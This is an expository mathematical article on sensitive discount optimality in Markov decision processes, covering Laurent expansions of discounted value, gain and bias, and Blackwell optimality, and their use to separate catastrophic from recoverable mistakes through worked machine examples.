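# Sensitive discount optimality as a formal language for catastrophic and recoverable harm

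## What distinguishes a catastrophe from a mistake one can recover from?

Sensitive discount optimality is a family of criteria for choosing between courses of action whose consequences continue forever. David Blackwell and Arthur Veinott developed it in the 1960s, within the mathematics of sequential decisions, for a decision maker who values distant rewards almost as highly as present ones. In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, used the same mathematics to define exactly what makes an action catastrophic.

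Intuitively, a mistake is recoverable if its losses eventually end, and catastrophic if they continue forever. A bakery that closes for a week to repair its oven loses a week's takings and then trades as before. If it loses its only premises and has no prospect of finding others, it loses the takings of every future week. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reserves "catastrophe" for errors that nobody can repair, such as a self-driving car's crash, which the car cannot make up for by driving superbly afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) likewise uses "catastrophic" to mean "irreparable".

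One reason to define catastrophe precisely is that learning algorithms typically find out what works by trying things. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all theorems that guarantee good long-run performance assume the learner can recover from any error. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this assumption is unacceptable for an algorithm that controls a spaceship or takes part in surgery, at least where a simulation cannot stand in for the real thing. An engineer who wants to know whether a theorem covers such a case has to know which errors there count as unrecoverable. Existing usage helps only a little. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" informally for a single error that ruins the whole attempt, and leave the precise assumptions to their individual models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the payoff in each round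 is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the modeller must decide beforehand what a catastrophe is.

People are also less sure how to judge harm when the larger loss is temporary and the smaller one is permanent. Most owners would rather have a machine that produces one per cent less forever than one that stands idle for ten years and then works perfectly, even though only the first loss is permanent. A formal test at least lets us say what a person commits to by insisting that permanence is what matters.

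### A machine and its mishaps

The test is set in a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of repeated choice. An MDP specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward at every step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The abstract of Blackwell's 1962 paper "Discrete dynamic programming", reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica, describes someone who observes the state of a system about once a day and picks an action, which brings an immediate income and moves the system to a new state. Unless stated otherwise, "MDP" will mean a finite MDP, which has finitely many states and actions.

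Take a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs normally. At each step its operator can run it with care, which brings in the 1 and leaves the machine as it was, or can do something careless. Five kinds of carelessness give five mishaps:

- A scratch costs a single amount c. The machine goes on earning as before.
- A breakdown stops the machine for L steps, during which it earns 0. Then it returns to normal.
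- Wear lowers the machine's earnings by δ per step, for ever.
- Ruin leaves the machine earning 0, for ever.
- A postponement makes a single reward of 1 arrive one step late. The machine earns 0 now and 2 at the next step, and then returns to normal.

In each case the operator makes one mistake and afterwards runs the machine as well as its condition allows. The loss is the difference between what the machine then earns and what it would have earned without the mistake.

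The introduction to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* notes that decisions usually bring an immediate gain or loss and also change how the system will behave later. The scratch causes only an immediate loss. The harm of ruin comes almost entirely from the change in later behaviour. On the day ruin happens, the machine loses only one step's income, so comparing that day's losses alone would wrongly rank a bad scratch as worse than ruin.

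A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state, as in "run the machine with care whenever it works", and a deterministic policy chooses without any randomness. If a mishap leaves the machine in its working state or brings it back there, as a scratch or a breakdown does, a stationary, deterministic policy can never cause it just once, because the policy does the same thing every time the machine is working. A mishap is recoverable only if it eventually stops, since repeating even a small one for ever amounts to a permanent loss. An operator whose policy is to scratch the machine at every step loses c per step for ever, which is the same as wear. Even losing 1 to a scratch every hundred steps is equivalent, in the long run, to a permanent loss of 0.01 per step.

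An absorbing state is one that no action leads out of, such as "ruined" or "worn". Whether a state is recurrent or transient depends on the policy. A state is recurrent if the process, once there, is certain to return to it, and transient if there is some chance that it never will. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) draws the same distinction by the expected number of visits to a state when the process starts there, which is infinite for a recurrent state and finite for a transient one. Suppose the machine begins in the middle of a repair and its operator is careful from then on. The repair states are transient, because the machine passes through them and never breaks down again, while the working state is recurrent. If the operator instead causes a breakdown whenever the machine works, all those states are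 recurrent.

An MDP is communicating if, for any two of its states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. A machine that can break down but cannot wear out or go to ruin is communicating, since repair always brings it back and a careless operator can always break it again. A machine that can be ruined is not, because nothing leads from "ruined" to "working". Theorists who want to exclude permanent losses often assume a communicating MDP. This works because an agent that has made a mistake can always return to wherever the best earnings are and stay there. But the assumption also excludes harmless irreversible changes. If the owner can move a machine once, irreversibly, to another factory where it earns exactly the same, the MDP is not communicating, even though the move costs nothing. A definition of catastrophe therefore has to specify whether the agent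 must be unable to return to a state or unable to return to an income.

### Discounting and the interest rate

Over an endless future, a loss can't always be measured by subtracting the total reward with the mishap from the total without it. The total is infinite for the undamaged machine, the scratched machine and, as long as δ is less than 1, the worn machine, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Averaging the reward per step over an ever longer run avoids the infinities but can miss a loss. The scratched and undamaged machines both average 1, even though the scratch reduced the reward.

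Discounting keeps every total finite. One fixes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and counts a reward that arrives t steps ahead at γ^t of its face value. The discounted value of a policy π from a state s is then

v_γ(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where r_t is the reward at step t and E denotes the expectation over whatever chance the process involves. For the undamaged machine this is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 a lifetime of normal running is worth 100. Some authors, Kosoy among them, multiply discounted value by 1−γ to get what is here called the normalised value. The undamaged machine then has a value of 1 whatever the discount factor, and a loss appears as a share of what the machine could have earned.

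The discount factor γ can also be expressed as an interest rate, ρ = (1−γ)/γ. A reward of 1 due at the next step is worth γ = 1/(1+ρ) now, which is its present value at interest rate ρ. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3 per cent per step. As γ rises towards 1, ρ falls towards 0. Writers use whichever makes the algebra shorter. For example, *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) defines its thresholds with discount factors and then states its main results in interest rates.

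The discount factor can stand for different things. Dewanto and Gallagher list environments in which it represents a feature of the situation, such as inflation or a person's preference for having things sooner. It can also represent the risk of a sudden end. If everything has a probability of 1−γ of stopping at each step, for reasons outside the agent's control, then the expected total reward before the end equals the discounted value. The process then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a thousand at γ = 0.999. This average roughly indicates how far ahead the agent is looking. In many other environments the discount factor represents no such feature, and the modeller adds it to make the mathematics easier, so there is no reason in the problem itself to choose 0.99 over 0.999.

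### Ranking mishaps by how fast they grow

That arbitrariness matters because the choice of γ can change the ranking of the mishaps. The table gives the discounted cost of each mishap at four discount factors, assuming a scratch of c = 5, a breakdown of L = 10 steps and wear of δ = 0.01, and that each mishap occurs at the present step.

| Mishap | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
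| Postponement | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Scratch | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breakdown | 6.51 | 9.56 | 9.96 | 10.00 |
| Wear | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Ruin | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.9, the discounted loss from wear is a fiftieth of the loss from the scratch, so an operator who had to choose would accept the wear. At γ = 0.999, the loss from wear is twice that from the scratch and equal to that from the breakdown. At γ = 0.9999, it is ten times the loss from the breakdown. The values of γ at which these rankings change depend on the sizes of the losses. For example, a scratch of c = 500 is worse than ruin at γ = 0.99 but better than ruin at γ = 0.999. For any fixed γ, then, a large enough temporary loss outweighs any given permanent one.

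The proposal is to look along the rows, rather than at any single column, to see how the cost of each mishap changes as the agent becomes more patient, that is, as γ approaches 1 and the interest rate approaches 0. The costs of ruin and wear grow without limit, tenfold for every tenfold extension of the agent's horizon. The cost of the breakdown levels off at L, here 10, the cost of the scratch stays at c, and the cost of the postponement shrinks to zero. Ranked by growth, wear and ruin are above the scratch and the breakdown for any values of c, L and δ, as long as δ is greater than zero, and the postponement is below them all. The ranking is the same if the mishap happens fifty steps from now instead of today, because the extra factor of γ^50 also approaches 1.

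This ranking places wear and ruin together, although the loss from ruin is a hundred times as large at every discount factor in the table. Wear reduces output by one per cent, which few owners would call a catastrophe.

The postponement belongs on the list, though it is the finest distinction the ranking has to draw. The machine's undiscounted earnings, added up a step or two later, are exactly what they would have been without the delay. Economists and decision theorists take such delays seriously. *An axiomatic basis for Veinott's average overtaking criterion* (Jonsson, 2017) derives another of Veinott's rules for judging endless sequences of rewards from axioms that include principles of compensation for postponed streams of payoffs.

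The mathematics behind the ranking is older than its use for catastrophes. In 1962 Blackwell studied how to maximise income when the future counts in full, at a discount factor of 1, and treated that case as the limit of cases in which it counts slightly less. Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, records two standards that Blackwell set. An optimal policy is best at every discount factor sufficiently near 1. A "nearly optimal" policy falls short of the best discounted value by an amount that tends to 0 as the discount factor tends to 1. The machine's operator can still meet the weaker standard after causing one postponement, but not after causing one scratch. In 1969 Veinott fitted these standards into an infinite sequence of increasingly selective criteria, based on a series for discounted value in powers of the interest rate. *Thresholds for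 sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) describes the sequence as interpolating between the long-run average reward and Blackwell's optimality.

Both men were choosing between policies. Kosoy (2017) went from there to classifying mistakes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a post about an agent that can hand over decisions to an advisor. The advisor need not be very good, but it must never take a catastrophic action, so Kosoy had to define one. Roughly, an action is catastrophic if the share it loses of everything the agent could have earned does not shrink to zero as the interest rate goes to zero. Her 2019 paper illustrates the idea with an environment that is essentially the machine and its ruin. An agent receives 1 per step as long as it takes one action, but if it ever takes the other, it moves to a state where it receives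 0 forever, whatever it does.

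## How does the value of a policy expand as the interest rate goes to zero?

When the interest rate ρ is close to 0, the discounted value of a stationary policy equals a series in powers of ρ. The first term grows like 1/ρ and depends only on the policy's long-run average reward. The second term approaches a constant, and the later terms go to zero. The lowest power of ρ at which two policies' series differ shows whether the worse policy's loss is permanent or temporary.

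### Value as a matrix equation

Fix a stationary policy in an MDP with N states. Once the policy makes all the choices, the process is a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Let P be the N-by-N matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and let r be the column of expected rewards, one for each state. The power P^t contains the probabilities for t steps, so P^t r lists the expected reward t steps ahead from each starting state. The column of discounted values is therefore

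v = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

Everything after the first r is the same sum again, one step later, so v = r + γPv. Moving the v terms to one side gives (I − γP)v = r, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

This inverse exists for every γ below 1 but not at γ = 1. Each row of P adds up to 1, so I − P maps a column of ones to a column of zeros and therefore has no inverse. In *Discrete dynamic programming*, Blackwell (1962) took the limit as γ approaches 1, which he thought rather simpler than the approach of Ronald Howard, who had studied the same problem in a book two years earlier. The series describes how v behaves as γ approaches 1.

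In a finite model, the value v of a stationary, deterministic policy has a Laurent series in ρ, meaning a power series that may include negative powers, and the series starts at ρ⁻¹ at the earliest. Feinberg and He (2026) note in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that v is a rational function of γ, that is, a ratio of two polynomials. This follows from the formula for inverting a matrix. If a rational function becomes infinite at γ = 1, it grows like some positive whole power of 1/(1−γ). But if no reward is larger than R in size, v can't be larger than R/(1−γ) in size, so that power can only be the first. This argument doesn't work with infinitely many states, and *Sensitive Optimality Criteria in Countable State Dynamic Programming* uses an extra condition to derive the expansion.

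### The long-run average and the deviations from it

To find the coefficients, we separate the chain's long-run behaviour from its behaviour before it settles down. The limiting matrix P* describes the long run and is the limit of the average of I, P, P², …, P^(T−1) as T goes to infinity. Its row s gives the share of time that the chain eventually spends in each state if it starts in s. The averages converge even when the powers do not, as in a chain that alternates between two states and spends half its time in each. One more step doesn't change a long-run average, so PP* = P*P = P*, and also P*P* = P*.

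The deviation matrix H describes the settling down:

H = (I − P + P*)⁻¹ − P*.

The matrix I − P + P* is invertible. If the powers of P converge, H is also the sum of P^t − P* over all t from 0 onwards. Its entry in row s and column s′ is then the expected number of extra visits the chain makes to s′ when it starts in s, compared with visiting s′ at the long-run rate from the beginning. If the powers keep cycling, the partial sums are averaged instead. Taylor (1976), in *A laurent series for the resolvent of a strongly continuous stochastic semi-group*, proves the corresponding expansion for continuous-time processes, where an integral of the deviations replaces the sum.

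The derivation needs two facts about H, both of which follow from its definition: (I − P)H = I − P*, and P*H = 0. Since γ = 1/(1+ρ), the equation for v becomes

v = (1+ρ)(ρI + I − P)⁻¹ r.

Now split r into P*r and the remainder r − P*r, and invert the matrix on each part separately.

Since (I − P)P*r = 0, applying ρI + I − P to P*r multiplies it by ρ. The inverse therefore divides it by ρ, giving P*r/ρ.

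For r − P*r, the answer is Hr − ρH²r + ρ²H³r − …, which we can check by applying ρI + I − P to it. Applying I − P removes one H from every term and gives (r − P*r) − ρHr + ρ²H²r − …, while applying ρI gives ρHr − ρ²H²r + …. When we add the two, everything cancels except r − P*r.

Adding the two results gives the full expansion:

v = (1+ρ)(ρ⁻¹y₋₁ + y₀ + ρy₁ + ρ²y₂ + …),

where y₋₁ = P*r, y₀ = Hr, and in general y_n = (−1)^n H^(n+1) r for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

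Miller and Veinott published this series in 1969, in "Discrete dynamic programming with a small interest rate". Hordijk (1974), in *On the Convergence of the Average Expected Return in Dynamic Programming*, restates it and notes that it converges whenever ρ is less than 1/‖H‖, where ‖H‖ measures the size of H. Each term has one more factor of ρH than the last, so the terms shrink at least geometrically when ρ‖H‖ is below 1. In a finite model H is a fixed matrix with finite entries, so every sufficiently small interest rate satisfies the condition.

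The form of the series varies slightly between papers. Hordijk expands the normalised value, which moves every power up by one, so his series starts with a constant. Allamigeon and colleagues discount even the first reward, which removes the factor 1+ρ. Neither choice affects which coefficient differs first between two policies.

For many purposes the first two coefficients are enough. Since (1+ρ)/ρ equals 1/(1−γ), the expansion implies

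v = y₋₁/(1−γ) + y₀ + a remainder that tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this truncated form to Blackwell's 1962 paper, seven years before the full series.

### What the coefficients measure

The coefficient y₋₁ = P*r is the gain, the average reward per step in the long run. It weights each state's reward by the share of time the chain spends there. If two policies have different gains, the gap between their values grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Hordijk used the series to prove that, in a finite model, as n grows, the best average income over n steps converges to the limit that the best normalised value reaches as γ approaches 1.

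The coefficient y₀ = Hr is the bias, the total by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the gain before the chain settles down. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example of two policies with the same gain but different biases. From a middle state, an agent can take a left loop, with rewards of 2 and then 0, or a right loop, with rewards of 0 and then 2. Both loops return it to the middle and average 1 per step. Always going left has a bias of 0.5, and always going right has a bias of −0.5. At γ = 0.99, the leftward policy has a value of about 100.502, made up of 100 from the gain, 0.5 from the bias and a remainder of about 0.002.

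*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines each higher coefficient y_n as the bias the policy would have if the reward in each state were −y_(n−1) instead of the real reward. For example, if the rewards eventually stop, the gain is 0, and a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now adds 1 to y₀, whatever t is, and −(t+1) to y₁. So y₀ is the total reward the agent receives, and y₁ is lower the longer the agent has to wait for it.

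These coefficients differ greatly in practical importance for a program that learns discounted values directly. Schneckenreither describes a grid of four squares on which the best policy earns an average of 7 per step. At γ = 0.99, the gain alone contributes 700 to the value of every square, and the program has to find the best moves from much smaller differences in value. He therefore proposes an algorithm that estimates the gain separately and subtracts it.

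### A machine that breaks down by chance

Suppose a two-state chain describes a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and 0 while it is broken. A working machine breaks by the next step with probability 0.05, and a broken one works again at the next step with probability 0.2. If we list the working state first, the transition matrix P has rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.8), and the reward vector r is the column (1, 0).

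In the long run, breakdowns and repairs must be equally frequent. If the machine works a fraction x of the time, then 0.05x = 0.2(1−x), which gives x = 0.8. Both rows of P* are therefore (0.8, 0.2), and the gain is 0.8 from either state.

The matrix I − P + P* has the rows (0.85, 0.15) and (0.6, 0.4). Its inverse has the rows (1.6, −0.6) and (−2.4, 3.4). Subtracting P* leaves H, with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−3.2, 3.2). The bias Hr is thus 0.8 if the machine starts out working and −3.2 if it starts out broken.

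We can confirm the first of these numbers without matrices. A machine that works now will be working t steps later with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75^t. Its expected earnings therefore exceed the gain by 0.2 now, 0.15 at the next step, 0.1125 at the step after that, and so on, and these excesses add up to 0.8. The two biases differ by 4 because a repair takes five steps on average, and the owner misses the average earnings of 0.8 at each of them.

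In this chain H² = 4H, so each coefficient after y₀ is −4 times the one before it. y₁ is −3.2 for a working machine and 12.8 for a broken one. The table compares the exact values with the approximations. The two- and three-term rows include the factor 1+ρ, which the truncated form omits from the bias term.

| | Working, γ = 0.9 | Working, γ = 0.99 | Broken, γ = 0.9 | Broken, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
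| One term: gain/(1−γ) | 8.0000 | 80.0000 | 8.0000 | 80.0000 |
| Truncated form: gain/(1−γ) + bias | 8.8000 | 80.8000 | 4.8000 | 76.8000 |
| Two terms of the series | 8.8889 | 80.8081 | 4.4444 | 76.7677 |
| Three terms of the series | 8.4938 | 80.7754 | 6.0247 | 76.8983 |
| Exact value | 8.6154 | 80.7767 | 5.5385 | 76.8932 |

The gain is the same for a working machine and a broken one, and using the gain term alone leaves an error that does not vanish as γ rises. For the working machine, this error is 0.62 at γ = 0.9 and 0.78 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches the bias of 0.8. Over the same rise in γ, the error falls from 0.27 to 0.03 with two terms and from 0.12 to about 0.001 with three. Extra terms reduce the error slowly at γ = 0.9, because ρ is 0.111 and each term is still 44 per cent of the size of the previous one.

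The series converges here for ρ below 0.25, or γ above 0.8. The general conditions are stricter than necessary. If we measure a matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values, Hordijk's condition requires γ above about 0.865, and Sladký's, which uses the inverse of I − P + P* in place of H, requires γ above about 0.853. A chain that settles slowly can require γ much closer to 1. If breakdowns and repairs were both a hundred times less likely, the gain would still be 0.8, but the biases would be a hundred times larger and the series would converge only for γ above 0.9975.

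### The order of each mishap

The machine in the five mishaps at the beginning never breaks by chance, so its values are simpler. If the operator is careful, a working, worn or ruined machine stays in that state. Its reward is then the same at every step, so its bias is 0 and its value is its gain divided by 1−γ: 1/(1−γ) if it is working, (1−δ)/(1−γ) if it is worn and 0 if it is ruined. A machine that needs k more steps of repair has the same gain as a working machine, 1, but a bias of −k.

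The costs follow by subtraction. The earlier figures are for a loss that starts at the present step. In many models, a careless action still earns the present step's income and the loss starts one step later, which multiplies every cost by γ.

| Mishap | Cost if the loss starts now | Cost if it starts at the next step | As γ → 1 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | 1/(1−γ) | γ/(1−γ) | grows like 1/(1−γ) | −1 |
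| Wear | δ/(1−γ) | δγ/(1−γ) | grows like δ/(1−γ) | −1 |
| Breakdown | (1−γ^L)/(1−γ) | γ(1−γ^L)/(1−γ) | tends to L | 0 |
| Scratch | c | γc | tends to c | 0 |
| Postponement | 1−γ | γ(1−γ) | shrinks like 1−γ | 1 |

The order of a loss is the power of 1−γ that it scales with as γ approaches 1. Powers of ρ give the same order, because ρ/(1−γ) = 1/γ, which tends to 1. For ruin, the two cost columns differ by exactly 1, the income of a single step. This difference is a loss of order 0, so it becomes negligible compared with 1/(1−γ).

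The breakdown costs 1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1). Each of the L terms tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, so the cost tends to the constant L. For γ near 1, it is about L − ½L(L−1)(1−γ). With L = 10, this approximation gives 9.55 at γ = 0.99, where the exact cost is 9.56, but 5.5 at γ = 0.9, where the exact cost is 6.51.

In Schneckenreither's two loops, the agent can postpone a reward of 2 by one step if it goes right once and then left forever. Its other rewards are unchanged, so the gain and the bias are the same as if it had always gone left. At γ = 0.99 its value is about 100.482 instead of 100.502, a difference of 0.02, or 2(1−γ).

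When a choice involves a loss at one order and a benefit at another, the lower-order term outweighs the other once ρ is small enough. Allamigeon and colleagues prove more generally that the first nonzero coefficient of such a series determines its sign for small enough ρ. Suppose the operator can collect a one-off bonus of 5 by accepting wear of δ = 0.01 per step from the next step onwards. The wear reduces the policy's value by δγ/(1−γ), which is 0.01/ρ. The operator therefore gains overall if ρ is above 0.002 and loses at every lower interest rate, which means at every γ above about 0.998. With a larger bonus, this threshold for γ would be closer to 1 but still below it.

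### Mistakes that a policy repeats

The losses in the table are for a single mishap, but a stationary policy can repeat one. If two stationary policies differ in a single state, the difference between their values is the loss from deviating once in that state, multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to it under the deviating policy. Allamigeon and colleagues show that, if the chain can reach the state, this number grows like 1/ρ for a recurrent state and tends to a constant for a transient one. Repeating a mistake forever therefore lowers the order of the loss in ρ by one.

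A scratch at every step has order −1, like wear. Postponement has order 1 when it happens once and order 0 when it becomes habitual. With habitual postponement, the machine earns 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, which is worth 2γ/(1−γ²), while careful running is worth 1/(1−γ). The loss is therefore 1/(1+γ), which tends to one half as γ approaches 1.

Ruin is different because it can happen only once. Under a policy that ruins the machine, the working state is transient, and a single visit to it causes the whole loss of order −1.

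## What do gain, bias, n-discount and Blackwell optimality each demand?

All four criteria compare policies by the coefficients of the series for discounted value, starting with the gain and using each later coefficient only to break ties on all the earlier ones. Gain optimality uses only the first coefficient, bias optimality the first two, n-discount optimality those up to order n, and Blackwell optimality all of them.

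### The definitions

Let y_k(π, s) be the coefficient of order k for policy π from state s, so that y₋₁ is the gain and y₀ the bias. A policy is gain optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any state. It is bias optimal if it is gain optimal and no other gain-optimal policy has a higher bias from any state. The bias comparison excludes policies with a lower gain because a policy can have a high bias by earning a lot at first and less from then on.

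Veinott's definition of 1969 covers both cases and continues beyond them. A policy π* is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, if for every policy π and every state s

lim inf ρ^(−n) [v(π*, s) − v(π, s)] ≥ 0 as ρ → 0.

The lim inf is the lowest value that the expression keeps approaching as ρ shrinks. Between two stationary policies, it is an ordinary limit, possibly infinite. For n = −1, the factor in front is ρ, so any difference that stays finite disappears. For n = 1, the factor is 1/ρ, which magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish.

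Substituting the two series gives a difference in value of (1+ρ) times the sum of ρ^k d_k, where d_k = y_k(π*, s) − y_k(π, s). If m is the lowest order at which d_m is not zero, the expression in the condition behaves like d_m ρ^(m−n) for small ρ. If m is less than n, it goes to plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of d_m. If m equals n, it tends to d_n, and if m is greater than n, it tends to 0. So the condition fails only if d_m is negative and m is at most n. This is a lexicographic comparison of the coefficients, like the way a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Therefore n = −1 gives gain optimality, n = 0 gives bias optimality, and a policy that meets the criterion for one n also meets it for every smaller n.

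Each criterion also limits the order of a policy's loss, the amount by which its value falls below the maximum. O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Strong and n-Present-Value Optimal Policies*, require this loss to be at most a constant times ρ^(n+1). A gain-optimal policy (n = −1) can therefore have losses of order ρ^0 or higher, and a bias-optimal policy (n = 0) only losses of order ρ^1 or higher.

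A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some γ₀ below 1, it has the highest discounted value from every state at every discount factor from γ₀ up to 1. In a finite MDP, this is the same as being n-discount optimal for every n. Sladký places Blackwell's two 1962 standards on this scale, with "nearly optimal" at n = 0 and "optimal" at n = ∞.

### Four ways to start a machine

The following example distinguishes the levels. An operator can start a new machine in four ways. A careful start earns 1, and the machine earns 1 per step from then on. A delayed start earns 0 and then 2, after which the machine runs normally. A rough start scratches the machine and loses 5. An overdriven start earns a bonus of 5 but wears the machine, which then earns only 0.99 per step.

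| Start | Reward now | Rewards afterwards | Gain | Bias | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 per step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed | 0 | 2 once, then 1 per step | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rough | −4 | 1 per step | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| Overdriven | 6 | 0.99 per step | 0.99 | 5.01 | −5.01 |

The machine is new only once, so a stationary policy can make each of these mistakes without repeating it. The overdriven start has the highest bias of the four but is not gain optimal. The rough start is gain optimal but not bias optimal. Its y₁ is higher than the careful start's, but this makes no difference because its bias is lower. The delayed start is bias optimal, but its value is lower than the careful start's at every discount factor below 1, so only the careful start is Blackwell optimal.

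At γ = 0.9, however, the overdriven start is worth 14.91 and the careful start 10. The overdriven start is worth more until γ reaches about 0.998, the threshold found earlier for the same bonus and wear.

### Why a Blackwell optimal policy exists

Blackwell proved that in a finite MDP, some policy is optimal at every discount factor γ close enough to 1. The optimal choice therefore can't keep switching between two policies forever as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give a proof that counts the roots of polynomials.

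For any two stationary, deterministic policies, the value of each from a state s is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, and so is the difference between their values. This difference is zero only where its numerator is zero, and a polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. Therefore, either the two policies have the same value from s at every discount factor, or which one has the higher value changes only finitely many times as γ varies.

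For every pair of policies and every state from which their values differ for some γ, take the largest γ below 1 at which the two values are equal, if there is one. Let γ̄ be the largest of these numbers. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many stationary, deterministic policies, so there are finitely many such numbers and γ̄ is below 1. For γ between γ̄ and 1, the ranking of any two policies from a given state stays the same.

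Finally, for any discount factor above γ̄, a standard result on discounted problems guarantees that a single stationary, deterministic policy has the highest value from every state. Since the ranking of policies doesn't change above γ̄, that policy is best for every discount factor between γ̄ and 1, which makes it Blackwell optimal. The argument doesn't show how close γ̄ is to 1, and in some models it is extremely close.

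*Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) tracks how the best policy changes with the discount factor γ in a taxicab problem from Howard's book, presented with three states and two actions in each. For γ below 0.14, the best policy takes the larger immediate reward in every state. The best action changes in one state at γ = 0.14, in another at 0.52 and in the last at 0.79. From 0.79 on, the best policy takes the smaller immediate reward in every state, and this policy is Blackwell optimal. Its gain is about 13.3, compared with 9.2 for the policy that is best below 0.14.

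With infinitely many states, there can be infinitely many policies, and the proof no longer works, but a Blackwell optimal policy may still exist. The lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* describe a server that has two classes of customer and can't interrupt a job once it has begun. First-class customers pay more. At any given interest rate, the best rule is either to serve everyone but put first-class customers first, or to serve only first-class customers so that the server is free when they arrive. If the server has enough capacity for all the arrivals, the first rule is Blackwell optimal. The second rule gives up every second-class payment for ever, which is a loss of order −1.

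### Solving one order at a time

Blackwell's proof establishes that the policy exists without constructing it. In 1969 Miller and Veinott supplied an algorithm, which starts from any stationary policy and repeatedly improves it. To find an improvement, it asks what would change if the agent took some other action a once, in state s, and followed its present policy π from then on. The discounted value would change by

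r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. If we substitute the series for v and use the fact that γ(1+ρ) = 1, this becomes

ψ₋₁/ρ + ψ₀ + ρψ₁ + ρ²ψ₂ + …,

with the coefficients

- ψ₋₁(s, a) = E[y₋₁(s′)] − y₋₁(s)
- ψ₀(s, a) = r(s, a) − y₋₁(s) + E[y₀(s′)] − y₀(s)
- ψ_k(s, a) = −y_(k−1)(s) + E[y_k(s′)] − y_k(s) for k = 1, 2 and so on.

The immediate reward r appears only in ψ₀, so whether a single action causes a permanent loss depends entirely on where the action leads.

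Veinott's nested optimality equations require the largest ψ₋₁ in each state to be 0. Among the actions with ψ₋₁ = 0, the largest ψ₀ must be 0. Among those that also have ψ₀ = 0, the largest ψ₁ must be 0, and so on. If a policy's coefficients satisfy all the equations, no single deviation improves on it at small interest rates. If the coefficients fail an equation at some order, some action's first nonzero ψ is positive, and the algorithm switches to that action.

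The machine's operator might begin with the overdriven start. The table gives the first nonzero ψ for each alternative to the present start.

| Present start | Careful | Delayed | Rough | Overdriven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdriven | 0.01 at order −1 | 0.01 at order −1 | 0.01 at order −1 | – |
| Rough | 5 at order 0 | 5 at order 0 | – | −0.01 at order −1 |
| Delayed | 1 at order 1 | – | −5 at order 0 | −0.01 at order −1 |
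| Careful | – | −1 at order 1 | −5 at order 0 | −0.01 at order −1 |

At first, all three alternatives improve the gain by 0.01, so the gain alone gives no reason to prefer one. Suppose the operator switches to the rough start. Going back to the overdriven start would now lower the gain, while the equation for order 0 shows an improvement of 5 from either a careful or a delayed start. If the operator switches to the delayed start, the careful start ties with it at orders −1 and 0 but is better at order 1. Once the operator switches to the careful start, every alternative has a negative first nonzero entry, so the algorithm stops. If the operator broke each tie by comparing later orders as well, a single step would be enough.

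The algorithm always terminates. If the new policy has transition matrix P′, its value exceeds the old policy's by (I − γP′)⁻¹ applied to the vector of one-step improvements. This inverse is the sum I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …, which has no negative entries. So if each change of action is an improvement at small interest rates, the new policy is at least as good from every state and better from at least one. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and there are only finitely many policies.

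To guarantee optimality at order n, one has to solve the equations up to order n+1. Suppose an operator scratches a working machine at every step. Careful running and scratching both lead back to "working", so ψ₋₁ is 0 for both actions and the first equation does not distinguish them. Yet scratching at every step lowers the gain by c. The difference appears in ψ₀, because a single scratch is a loss of order 0. Sladký proves that solving the equations one order further is always sufficient.

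### How many orders matter

There are infinitely many equations, but after a certain order the rest hold automatically. Veinott showed that in an MDP with N states, every N-discount optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher report a later refinement that lowers the bound to N minus the number of recurrent classes under the Blackwell optimal policy. A recurrent class is a group of states that the process never leaves once inside, and where it can reach any state from any other.

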